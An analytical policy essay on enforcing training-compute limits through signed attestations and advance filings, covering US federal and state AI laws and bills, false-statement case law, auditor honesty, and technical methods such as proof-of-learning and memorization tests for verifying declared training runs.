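It is unclear from the text whether companies had to report finished runs. BIS said in the preamble that the reports would cover activities "that occurred during that quarter" as well as plans for the following six months. The operative text applied to any company that "engages in, or plans" a covered activity, but its timing clause required companies to identify the planned ones. Suppose a company decided on a run on 20 April, started it on 25 April and finished on 10 July. The run was not yet planned at the 15 April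 reporting date and was over by the 15 July one. Under the preamble, the July notice had to include it. Under the timing clause, the company could argue that it had nothing to identify, and a court would start from the operative text.

The proposal is therefore a hybrid that mainly requires advance notice of plans, but on a fixed schedule like an attestation. It also includes some duty to report past activity, which BIS would have needed to state more clearly. A treaty that borrowed from it should put two separate lists on the form, one of runs since the last filing and one of runs planned before the next.

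BIS also included a limited statement that there was nothing to report. For seven quarters after filing a notice, a company with no covered activities would have had to confirm that it had none. After seven confirmations in a row, it could stop filing until it had something to report. This would have reminded a developer of its reporting duty every three months for almost two years after its last large run, and a false confirmation would have been easy to disprove.

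However, it would not have worked as a completeness statement, because a company with one run to report did not have to declare that there were no others. A company that hid its first large run would never have entered the system, so it would have had no false confirmation to answer for. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, a comment from a think tank, recommended a voluntary way for individual employees and third parties to report. That could have revealed some unreported runs without relying on the company.

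No officer had to sign the emails or describe how the company had gathered the information. BIS had a legal basis for demanding more, because it was using the Defense Production Act, which allows the president to take sworn testimony from companies.

President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, according to a note in the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, but the proposed rule was still listed under "Final Rule Stage" in the department's spring 2025 agenda, which Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) reproduced that September. The listing probably reflects an outdated agenda more than a plan to finish the rule. *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a summary of a later agenda by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, doesn't list the rule as either pending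 or withdrawn, but it covers only trade rules, so the omission is weak evidence of the rule's status.

The proposal appears never to have become a final rule. A later president could still use the Defense Production Act to order similar reports without new legislation from Congress. Federal policy now relies on voluntary cooperation. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), the president's June 2026 order set up voluntary testing before release and disclaimed any authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models, including their development. The disclaimer does not mention reporting after the fact, so requiring developers to attest would conflict with it less than requiring them to seek approval.

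### California's vetoed bill and its signed statements

Unlike the Commerce proposal, SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required a named signer. It would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million, and to some expensive fine-tuned versions.

The version that Newsom vetoed would have required a developer, before training a model, to protect it against theft, build the ability to shut it down completely, write a safety and security protocol, and make senior staff responsible for carrying out the protocol. But the developer would not have needed anyone's approval to start the run.

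Each year, the chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign a statement of compliance and send it to the state's Attorney General. The officer had to describe how she had verified compliance, including the materials she had reviewed and the tests that supported the statement. She also had to give contact details for outsiders whose work she had relied on. A treaty attestation needs almost exactly this account of what the signer knows. The bill also required an annual audit from 2026, and the lead auditor had to sign the report.

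The first draft, from February 2024, would have let a developer avoid many of the other duties by certifying, before training, that its model would not have hazardous capabilities. Developers who could not certify this would have had to submit annual certificates of compliance. Both documents would have been signed under penalty of perjury and sent to a new state office. In August 2024 legislators removed the office and the perjury clause but kept the annual statement, which developers would submit to the Attorney General.

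Even the strict draft would have met only part of a treaty's needs. Its annual statement covered whether the developer had followed its safety duties for a covered model. It did not list the year's runs with the FLOP used for each, and the officer did not have to declare that there were no other covered models. A treaty could combine SB 1047's signature and account of the signer's inquiry with a list of runs filed on the Commerce Department's schedule.

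### The laws that states have passed

California's current law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and dropped the signed annual statement. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks and review it at least once a year. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while giving public bodies the power to verify their claims.

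A developer can come under SB 53 as soon as it starts a large run, but most of what it must then publish concerns finished models. It must release a transparency report when it deploys a new model and report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. If the company keeps the model for its own use, it must send the state summaries of its risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries are the nearest equivalent to a quarterly attestation in current law. But they cover the dangers of using a model internally, and a developer could comply without revealing how many runs it had carried out.

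No officer has to sign the summaries or the framework. SB 53 does forbid large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, endorsed the bill and listed public accountability for framework commitments, with monetary penalties, among the bill's requirements. The prohibition is more useful when the framework is specific. An investigator can check whether a company kept the commitment "we will test the model every time training compute doubles", but a promise of "appropriate testing" is as hard to check as the statement "we complied".

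New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's design. It also relies on published frameworks and incident reports, but its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is shorter than California's. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. An outside firm will then sign a finding about compliance, in addition to what the developer publishes about itself.

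A Massachusetts state senate proposal would set a still shorter interval, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Developers would have to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess their models for catastrophic risks. Anthropic supports the proposal, while OpenAI and Google oppose it.

None of these states limits the size of a training run, so their legislators had little reason to require such an attestation. Under a treaty that limited training, the most important question would be whether a company had trained another model somewhere else. An auditor can confirm that the company tested its model as promised without asking that question.

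### Two federal bills that rely on outside evaluators

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would replace the main state rules with national ones. According to her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the act covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later substantial modifications. Large developers would register with a new Commerce Department official and have their compliance independently audited each year.

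The largest developers would also have to retain a licensed verification organization that could access their unredacted records at any time. If the organization found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development as well as its release. The bill would therefore let the government stop a training run in progress, though the government would receive no notice before the run began.

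Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill in Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes it as an early, private draft that builds on a policy framework the company published in June. That framework would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending, according to Quartz (2026).

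Under the draft, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess each developer and its models. They too would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. The government could then ask a federal judge in Washington to block the model's release or use, as CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported in October 2026. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Press accounts don't mention a list of training runs or a statement to be signed by a company officer.

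| Law or proposal | Status in November 2026 | Training or release? | Who signs a regular statement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department rule | Proposed in 2024, apparently never final | Training runs and large clusters | Nobody; the company sends an email |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Duties begin before training | A senior officer and the lead auditor, every year |
| California SB 53 | In force | Covers developers once training starts; model reports come at release | Nobody; the company sends risk summaries |
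| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Similar to SB 53 | No officer signs an account of training runs |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Similar to SB 53 | An independent auditor reports every year |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House | Covers developers once training starts; officials could suspend development | An independent auditor reports every year |
| Anthropic's draft | Private draft | Evaluates developers and models; a court could block release or use | Registered evaluators report periodically |

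### When routine reports are truthful

The newer laws and bills have largely replaced the company officer's signature with an outside auditor's report. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. A randomized experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives reason to doubt that this condition is enough.

Factories there with a high potential to pollute had to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The regulator certified the auditors and could remove them, but an auditor who reported high emissions risked losing the client. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

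The researchers worked with 473 factories over two years and randomly placed about half of them under new rules. Each of these factories got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central pool. Soon after the audits, independent teams remeasured the same chimneys at a random sample of factories. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The other factories kept the old system, and the researchers measured their emissions too.

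Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which suggests that auditors wrote down whatever number would pass. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories they audited also cut their pollution, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

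The researchers changed several things at once, so their results cannot show how much random assignment, the central pool and repeat measurements each contributed to the improvement. The results do show that certified professionals can routinely file false reports when the company they inspect hires them. Both federal proposals leave the hiring to the developer. Trahan's bill would at least have Congress's audit office report every year on whether the verification organizations are independent of the AI industry.

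Gujarat's auditors were outsiders, and a company officer who attests to her own employer's conduct has even more reason to report a passing number. A treaty could adapt the experiment by having the national authority choose an auditor for each attestation, pay from a common fund, and send a second team to check a random sample. The second team would find it harder to repeat the measurement than the one in Gujarat did. A factory is still running a few weeks after an audit, so the team can put a new probe in the chimney. By the time an attestation arrives, Run A has been over for weeks and its chips are training something else. The team could repeat the measurement only from the logs and checkpoints the company had kept, and it would need some way to tell whether the company had altered them.

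## What can the signer be held to before and after a run?

Suppose an inspector finds that a training run used three times the compute stated in the figure an officer signed. Whether she has committed a crime depends partly on when she signed. If she signed before the run, a prosecutor must show what she intended then. If she signed afterwards, the prosecutor can compare her figure with the logs, but must still show what she knew.

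In the United States, for example, general rules on false statements already cover most of what companies tell federal agencies. The main criminal provision, 18 U.S.C. § 1001, carries up to five years in prison and, for an individual, a fine of up to $250,000. Under *United States v. Shah* (1995), a decision of the Fifth Circuit federal appeals court, a prosecutor must prove that the statement was false, material (capable of influencing the agency), made with the required intent, and within an agency's jurisdiction.

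A filing to a national authority would meet the last condition, but one sent directly to a treaty body might not. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Misrepresentation and omission of facts*, an arms-export rule, addresses a similar doubt by treating false statements in export documents as made within an agency's jurisdiction. A law implementing the treaty could include a similar provision.

### A false statement about the future

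"We will use 8.4 × 10²² FLOP" describes a future event, but it can be false when the officer signs it if the officer does not intend to do what it says. The English Court of Appeal used similar reasoning in *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885). A company's directors had borrowed from the public, saying that they would use the money to improve buildings, buy horses and vans, and develop the supply of fish, when they really wanted it to pay pressing debts. The court rejected their lawyers' argument that they had only stated an intention. Lord Justice Bowen said that a man's state of mind is "as much a fact as the state of his digestion", although he admitted that it is very difficult to prove.

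*Edgington* was a civil claim for deceit, which the plaintiff could win by showing that the directors had been reckless about the truth. In an American prosecution, the government has to prove more. Nitin Shah ran a small company that sold irons to the government. On 7 July 1992 he telephoned a competitor to suggest that they share their bids. The next day he signed a bid certifying that he would not disclose his prices to competitors before the contract award, and a week later he faxed his bid to the competitor. A jury convicted him under section 1001, and the judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $5,000 fine.

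On appeal, Shah argued that a promise can be neither true nor false when it is made. The Fifth Circuit disagreed, because promising to do something implies an intention to do it. A promise made without that intention is false from the start. But breaking a promise is not enough for a conviction, as the government conceded. The Department of Justice's *False Statements as to Future Actions*, an archived page from its manual for prosecutors, adopts the same rule. The judges upheld the verdict but called the question of whether the evidence proved Shah's intention "a close one", even though he had proposed the scheme the day before he signed.

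In a compute case, the overrun alone would not show that the officer had lied, so the prosecutor would look for similar evidence. The officer might have discussed a larger run in a message before she signed, or the company might have tripled the budget two days after approval with no technical reason.

Wording also matters, because an estimate and a promise can each be false without the other. *Shah* discusses an earlier defendant who said that he would do some renovation work and that it would cost $88,000. Another appeals court overturned his conviction for the estimate, because nobody had shown that the work would have cost a different amount, but upheld his conviction for the promise, which he had never meant to keep. In a different case, a loan applicant projected an income based on full-time work while he or she was a student working part-time. The court allowed that prosecution because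 the projection depended on a present fact.

An authorization certificate should contain both an estimate and a promise to stay within the budget. It should also list the facts behind the estimate, such as the number of chips, the booking dates and the dataset size. An officer who declared a five-day booking when she knew the company had reserved the chips for three weeks would have made a false statement about the present, and the invoice would show it.

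### Changing the plan after signing

A company that intends to keep its promise and later changes its mind has not lied under these rules. On this ground, the Second Circuit overturned a judgment of more than $1.2 billion that the U.S. government had won in *United States ex rel. O'Donnell v. Countrywide Home Loans, Inc.* (2016). Countrywide, a mortgage lender, had promised to sell investment-quality mortgages to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies that buy home loans, and the government argued that it had knowingly sold them bad ones. According to the law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2016), the appeals court found that the government had not tried to prove that Countrywide meant to break its promise when it signed the contracts. *The Second Circuit Polices the Contract-Tort Boundary* (Klass, 2016) calls the missing element promissory fraud, making a promise that one does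 not intend to keep.

The government also had no evidence of fraudulent intent behind any later statements. An authority that collected a single certificate could test the officer's honesty on only one date. Reports during the run would add more dates, because an officer who wrote "no change to the plan" after approving a change would be making a new false statement.

The type of document can matter too. The Eleventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, held in *United States v. Blankenship* (2004) that sham equipment leases were not false documents, even though the parties probably never meant to carry them out. The judges reasoned that a contract gives each side a right to performance or compensation, whereas someone who certifies her future conduct in an application to a government programme is stating what she expects to do. On that reasoning, a signed application would support a prosecution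 better than a compute budget negotiated in a contract with the authority.

### Permit conditions and the duty to update

Export controls offer a way to punish an overrun without proving that the signer lied. Under BIS's *Enforcement and Protective Measures*, acting contrary to a licence is a violation, whatever the exporter intended when it applied. Similarly, if a training permit limited the example run to 9.2 × 10²² FLOP, exceeding that limit would be a violation even if the officer had signed in good faith.

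Intent would still affect the penalty. BIS can use administrative proceedings to fine an exporter or bar it from exporting, while a criminal conviction requires wilfulness. The maximum criminal penalty is a $1 million fine and, for an individual, 20 years in prison.

BIS also treats every certification as continuing in effect. An exporter must notify the agency in writing of any change in a material fact or intention, immediately after receiving information that would alert "a reasonably prudent person" to the change. Because the duty covers intentions, it would apply to a developer who described its plans honestly but decided mid-run to triple the compute. The prosecutor would no longer need to prove what the officer had intended in the spring. An email telling her about the new plan, followed by her failure to report it, would be much better evidence. The duty would also cover an officer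 who received the email but did not open it, if a reasonably prudent person would have.

People can dispute how soon "immediately" is, so some rules set a deadline. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes to notification* (1996) gives exporters of goods that fail American product rules two working days to report a change and the reason for it. That would be too slow for the example run, which adds 3.5 × 10²² FLOP in two days, or about 40% of its declared budget. A short run would instead need an amendment before the change.

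A permit can also require regular attestations. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Routine compliance and monitoring* (2020), companies licensed to photograph the Earth from satellites must certify every year that each material fact in the licence remains accurate, and explain any that is no longer accurate. The officer who signs has to reread what the company promised, which may uncover changes that nobody thought to report.

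### Saying what the company did

An officer who attests to 8.4 × 10²² FLOP when the company used 2.52 × 10²³ is wrong regardless of what she had planned, but she may argue that her words were literally true.

The Supreme Court's *Thompson v. United States* (2025) shows how far that argument can go. Patrick Thompson had borrowed $219,000 from a bank in three loans. When a debt collector working for a federal agency asked for the money with interest, Thompson said he had borrowed $110,000, the size of the first loan. The Court held unanimously that the banking statute used against him, section 1014, covers false statements but not misleading ones that are true. It sent the case back for a lower court to consider whether his words were false in context.

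An officer could do the same by reporting the first 8.4 × 10²² FLOP of a run and omitting the rest. Section 1001 is broader than section 1014, since it also forbids concealing a material fact by a trick or scheme, but *Thompson* does not settle how far it reaches. It would be safer not to depend on section 1001, because the BIS rules expressly forbid misleading statements, and an officer who left out the rest of the run would be plainly lying if he also had to state that the report was complete. Asking for each model's cumulative total would also rule out Thompson's defence, since he conceded that his answer would have been false if someone had asked whether he had borrowed $269,000.

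The harder disputes concern what the officer knew. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed, has two certifications that treat knowledge differently. Section 302 makes chief executives and finance chiefs personally certify their companies' financial reports and vouch for the internal controls behind them, as *Executive Certification Requirements in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* explains. An officer certifies the figures based only on what she knows. But she must also certify that she has set up controls to bring important information to her and has recently evaluated them, so she cannot simply plead that no one told her. For a training attestation, the equivalent would be a system that sends her the compute total of every run.

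Section 302 has no criminal penalty of its own. Section 906 requires a second certification, which does carry criminal penalties, according to the U.S. Code's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports*. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it falls short of the requirements faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to 10 years in prison. If she does so wilfully, the maximum is $5 million and 20 years. Before the act, the maximum for knowingly and wilfully filing a false report was $1 million and 10 years, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2004).

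Section 906 has two gaps that a treaty law could avoid. First, the officer must certify full compliance with the reporting rules, with no exception for trivial errors, although the Business Crimes Bulletin (2002) doubted that courts would punish those. A treaty law could settle this by stating a tolerance, such as 5% of the FLOP total. Second, the penalties apply to false certificates but do not mention missing ones. In a letter that Biden (2003) placed in the Senate record, in *Interpretation of Title IX of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, H.R. 3763*, the Justice Department said it could use other laws to prosecute executives who failed to file. A developer hiding a run has a reason not to file, so a treaty law should explicitly penalize failure to file.

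Heavy penalties have not made these cases easy to win. Two former executives of HealthSouth, a hospital company, pleaded guilty in 2003 to crimes that included false certification. Prosecutors then charged its founder, Richard Scrushy, who said his subordinates had hidden the fraud from him. The jury acquitted him of every charge despite guilty pleas from finance executives, The New York Sun reported in *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected*. For the act's fifth anniversary, a federal task force published a count of senior executives convicted of corporate fraud, according to the business magazine CFO, but this is less informative because it is not a count of false certifications.

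American courts generally treat an officer's deliberate ignorance as knowledge if she believed that something was very probably true and took active steps not to confirm it. Telling the engineers to send the compute logs only after she had signed would fit that test, but failing to ask for them might only be careless. Punishing recklessness would make conviction easier in such cases, but it would also put officers at risk of prison for trusting staff who deceived them. It seems better to punish carelessness with civil penalties and reserve prison for officers who knew or chose not to know.

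### Can the law make her report an illegal run?

The Fifth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution protects people from having to give evidence against themselves in a criminal case. Requiring an officer to sign an attestation can conflict with this protection if answering truthfully would mean admitting to taking part in an illegal run.

The leading case is *Marchetti v. United States* (1968). Federal law required people who took bets to register and pay a tax, and the tax authorities made the registrations available to prosecutors. Betting was illegal in Connecticut, where Marchetti worked, so registering would have helped the state convict him. The Supreme Court held that the government could not punish him for refusing.

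Marchetti's registration duty applied to a group that the law already treated as criminal almost everywhere, whereas most developers would have nothing illegal to report. The Court has been more willing to uphold duties that fall mainly on people acting lawfully, such as filing a tax return. An officer probably could not refuse the whole attestation, though she might decline to answer a particular question. She would have no right to answer it falsely, as the Court confirmed in *Brogan v. United States* (1998).

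Companies do not have the privilege against self-incrimination. An employee who keeps a company's records must hand them over even if they incriminate her personally, and a company that has to answer official questions must find someone who can do so without incriminating herself. The treaty law should therefore place the duty to attest on the company and require it to supply another signer if the usual officer claims the privilege, so that the government still gets the company's answer even without that officer's testimony.

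Filing in advance mostly avoids the self-incrimination problem, although the Supreme Court in *Marchetti* rejected the idea that the privilege covers only past acts. An officer who applies for a lawful run admits no violation, and one who plans an illegal run is unlikely to apply. The duty to update can raise the problem again, because an officer who reports that a run has already passed its limit admits a violation. Requiring notice before the run reaches its limit would reduce this risk, since the developer could still request an amendment or stop the run.

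### One overrun under both systems

Suppose the officer certifies in April that the example run will use 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, and the authority approves the run on condition that it stops at 9.2 × 10²² FLOP. The run starts on 1 June and uses about 1.75 × 10²² FLOP a day. On 3 June the engineers decide to train on three times as much data without telling the officer. The run passes the limit on 6 June. She learns of the change on 8 June, when the run has used 1.26 × 10²³ FLOP, half of the new planned total.

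Her certificate was true when she signed it, so a prosecutor has no case against her under section 1001. But the company has violated its permit, and it was also late with its update if the law counts the engineers' knowledge as its own. Her personal duty to report begins on 8 June. If she stops the chips and tells the authority that day, the company may face a civil penalty, but she has probably done nothing wrong. If she says nothing, the company will finish the model on 15 June, and the message that informed her will be evidence of a wilful violation.

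Under BIS's policy, a voluntary disclosure can reduce an administrative penalty only if it arrives before the government has learned of the violation from another source and opened an inquiry. Disclosure does not rule out prosecution. A treaty authority that wanted officers to stop runs on 8 June might promise more leniency.

Suppose instead that the country requires only a quarterly attestation and forbids runs above 10²³ FLOP. Here too, the company breaks the limit on 6 June, but the officer has nothing to file until 31 July. If she lets the run finish and then attests truthfully, she will admit the company's violation and perhaps her own. If she reports 8.4 × 10²² FLOP instead, the message of 8 June will show that she knew the figure was false. The authority would then have the strongest false-statement case possible in either system, but it would get that case more than six weeks after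 the model was complete.

Her position would change with what she knew:

| What the officer knew | Certificate signed in April | Attestation of 8.4 × 10²² FLOP signed in July |
|---|---|---|
| She planned the larger run all along | False, but the prosecutor needs evidence of her intention in April | False, and her knowledge is easier to prove |
| She told the engineers not to send her the logs during the run | True if she meant it; she may have breached the duty to update | False; a court may treat her deliberate ignorance as knowledge |
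| The engineers gave her forged logs | True; the company broke its permit | False, but she did not know |

In the last case, the company might also deny knowing that the attestation was false, if one team had the real logs and another prepared the attestation. American courts disagree about whether prosecutors can combine what different employees knew to prove that a company knew something. The treaty law could avoid that dispute by making the company pay a civil penalty for any materially wrong figure, without proof that anyone knew it was wrong.

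## How can a filing be checked against what the chips did?

Nobody can punish a false filing without evidence of what the chips did. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not yet been peer reviewed, divides the inspector's work into two tasks: showing that the declared uses of AI chips comply with the rules, and showing that there were no large undeclared uses. For a declared run, the inspector needs to know whether the declaration is accurate and whether the run was allowed. A developer might report 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a run that used 3 × 10²⁵, or it might accurately report data that include banned biological sequences and hope that nobody examines them. Detecting undeclared runs requires further methods, such as tracking chips, so everything below assumes that the inspector knows the run took place.

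Suppose the run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the first timeline trains a model with 250 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, using 11,000 H100 chips at 40% of their peak for 80 days. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for this scale, with thousands of chips working for months. The methods rely on samples and approximations, so they could easily miss a violation as small as the five-day run on 512 chips.

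### Several estimates of one total

The easiest check is to compare compute estimates based on different records, which requires no access to the chips. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, suggests this approach. For the example run, the architecture-based formula gives 6 × (250 × 10⁹) × (20 × 10¹²), or 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the hardware-based formula gives the same total. The regulator could make a third estimate from electricity use. If each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts, the run uses about 30 gigawatt-hours. An electricity bill for that amount would be inconsistent with a developer's claim to have used half as many chips.

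A developer could still pass by falsifying its figures consistently. To report 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, it could declare 6 trillion tokens instead of 20 trillion and claim that the chips reached 12% of their peak instead of 40%. Both formulas would then give the false total, and the electricity bill would fit because the developer reported the true number of chips. The regulator could question only the low utilization. Erben and colleagues accept that comparing estimates cannot detect this kind of fraud, since the developer supplies the inputs.

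Even a developer that lies carelessly in its filing might not be caught. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, and Erben and colleagues give a more than tenfold difference as an example of an implausible mismatch. If the developer changed the token count but forgot to adjust the utilization figure, its estimates would differ by a factor of 3.3, which would justify questions but prove little.

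If the developer rents its chips, the cloud provider has its own billing records. These show how many chips were rented and for how long, which puts a ceiling of 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP on the example run. That ceiling is too high to disprove a claim of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, though data on traffic between the chips would narrow the range. The check is also weaker if the developer divides the work among several providers or belongs to the same company as its provider. Erben and colleagues add that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, where the EU would struggle to demand records. A treaty would help, because each state could compel providers on its own territory to hand over their records.

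### Re-running parts of the training

An inspector can get stronger evidence by repeating some of the computation. Developers already save checkpoints during large runs, so she can load one, train on the data that supposedly came next, and see whether she arrives at the following checkpoint. Researchers proposed this method, called proof-of-learning, in 2021 as a way for developers to support a claim to own a model.

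Two honest runs of the same step differ slightly because of random variation in the hardware, so the inspector needs a tolerance. The cleverhans blog post *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning* (2021) puts the tolerance at about a hundredth of the average difference between two models trained separately with the same design, data and settings.

Yonadav Shavit built a scheme for policing large training runs around the same idea in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). It uses hashes. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and any change to the file produces a completely different string. The scheme works as follows:

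1. Before training, the developer commits to its data and settings.
2. During training, the chips occasionally record a hash of the parameters in their memory.
3. The developer keeps a transcript of the run, with the data, settings and checkpoints, until inspectors have examined it.
4. Inspectors read the hashes from a random sample of chips and ask for the transcript that explains each one.
5. They re-run some segments of that transcript and compare the results with the checkpoints.

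A developer who invented a transcript would therefore have to make it lead to parameters that its chips had already logged.

The size of the sample depends on how much of the record is false. If a share f of the segments is false and the inspector re-runs n of them at random, her chance of finding at least one is roughly

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

Suppose the example run has 1,000 segments of just under two hours each. If 100 are false, re-running 29 gives her a 95% chance of catching at least one. If 10 are false, she needs about 260 for the same chance, and if only one is false, she needs 950. The exact odds are slightly better than the formula gives, because she never re-runs the same segment twice. The same arithmetic applies to chips. If the developer had secretly moved 10% of the cluster to other work, snapshots taken from 29 random chips during that time would probably reveal it.

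Re-running 29 segments takes 2.9% of the original compute. An inspectorate with 500 H100s working at the same speed would still need 51 days to do it.

Shavit's scheme also depends on chips that keep accurate logs even when their owner wants false ones. Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the necessary technology was not yet available. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features in current and next-generation AI chips will be robust, and cite 55 vulnerabilities that researchers discovered in 2024 in comparable features of Intel and AMD chips.

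### Cheap tests for every segment

Re-running randomly chosen segments of a training run is unlikely to catch a single point where the record switches from one model to another. A developer could train one model openly for a while, then continue the record with checkpoints from another model that it had trained on secret data. Only the segment containing the switch would fail to reproduce, and an inspector who re-ran 29 segments out of 1,000 would have about a 3% chance of choosing it.

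Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, looked for tests cheap enough to apply to every segment. They found that a language model briefly remembers what it has just read. Loss measures how badly a model predicts a text, so they scored the memory of each piece of training data as

memorization = average loss on texts kept out of training − loss on this piece.

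The score for a piece of training data jumps at the first checkpoint after the model trains on it, then slowly falls. If the developer made up a checkpoint, or skipped data it claims to have used, the jump is missing or weaker. An inspector can see the pattern by testing 1% of the data.

Another tool from Choi and colleagues stops a developer from inventing a history for a finished model, whether by choosing convenient starting parameters or by arranging data so that each step leads towards the known result. The developer would have to compute a random seed from hashes of the whole dataset, plus a small number of its own choice. The seed fixes both the starting parameters and the order of the data. If the developer changes one character in one document, the seed changes and the data fall into a new order that no longer fits the checkpoints.

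The researchers tried the tests on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model that they trained on 8.8 billion tokens, saving 18 checkpoints. They also examined published checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 1 billion parameters.

| False record | What happened in the GPT-2 experiments |
|---|---|
| Two runs joined together | The parameters jumped at the join, and the model had no memory of the data before it |
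| Invented checkpoints between two real ones | The loss looked normal, but the memorization pattern was missing |
| Undeclared data added to one segment | The memorization test missed it; the parameters moved unusually far, and re-running exposed the difference |
| Declared data left out | The memorization test flagged even small omissions |

The tests take 1.3% as much compute as the original training, not counting any re-running. For the example run, that is about one day on the whole cluster.

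This 2023 work does not show that the tests would succeed on a frontier model. The GPT-2 run took about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP by the architecture-based formula, and the example run is more than four million times larger. The memory effect was clearer in larger models, which is encouraging, but it seemed to weaken near the end of training. The tests would also miss a modest amount of secret data in a few segments, and even a small share is a lot of text at frontier scale. Each segment of the example run contains 20 billion tokens, so 1% of one segment is 200 million tokens, or about 1,500 long books.

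### Work since 2023

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, a later paper by Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, addresses one part of the problem, the random variation between honest runs. If a re-run matched the original exactly, the inspector would not have to allow for small differences, and a forger could not hide changes among them.

*Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (Chang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks on proof-of-training, and defences against them, for companies that want to prove they own a model. Its results may not apply to a treaty, because the likely cheat in an ownership dispute is a thief who never paid for the training, whereas under a treaty it is the developer, which has all the real records and perhaps enough chips to construct false ones.

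Cryptographic proof would avoid much of the guesswork. *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, a thesis in TU Delft's repository, describes a protocol in which a trainer publicly commits to a dataset and submits a proof after training. An auditor can then confirm, without seeing the data, that the trainer computed every step correctly. But the protocol covers linear and logistic regression, which are far simpler than a language model. Choi and colleagues considered general methods of this kind too slow to be practical for large models.

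Baker and colleagues noted in 2025 that researchers had run only limited experiments on re-running and its supporting tests, and that new attacks remained possible. They list more checks an inspector could add, such as whether performance improves with compute at the usual rate, but do not know which combination would be enough.

### What an advance filing adds

An inspector can apply most of these tests to a finished run. For example, she can recompute Choi's seed from the data years later. But the developer has to know the rule for deriving the seed before the run starts, because nobody can add a derived seed to a run that began with an arbitrary one. So a treaty that relied entirely on attestations would still have to prescribe how developers set up their runs.

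The main gain from filing early is that the developer commits to its records on fixed dates. Suppose it sends the authority hashes of its code, data and settings with its application on 1 February, then sends a hash of each checkpoint when it saves one. If it changes the code on 3 May, the new code will not match the filed hash, so it must either report the change or leave a discrepancy for the inspector to find. It also cannot rewrite April's checkpoints in June without creating a mismatch. A developer that only attests has until 31 July to invent a consistent false history.

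During the run, the authority can also send the developer an unpredictable number to use in the training, for instance to change a random setting. Checkpoints that depend on the number must have been made after the authority sent it. Baker and colleagues suggest this kind of constraint, which works only if the authority knows about the run in time.

An inspector can compare the figures in the plan with what the chips did. Erben and colleagues would have developers notify the regulator when they commit resources, between a few days and two weeks before training. By then the developer can state the cluster's design, the utilization it expects, the shortest and longest likely duration, and the main milestones. By 1 May, after 30 of its 80 days, the example run should have used about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If it has used 22,000 chips instead of 11,000, the total by that date will be near 2.2 × 10²⁵,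 and the regulator can step in before the run ends.

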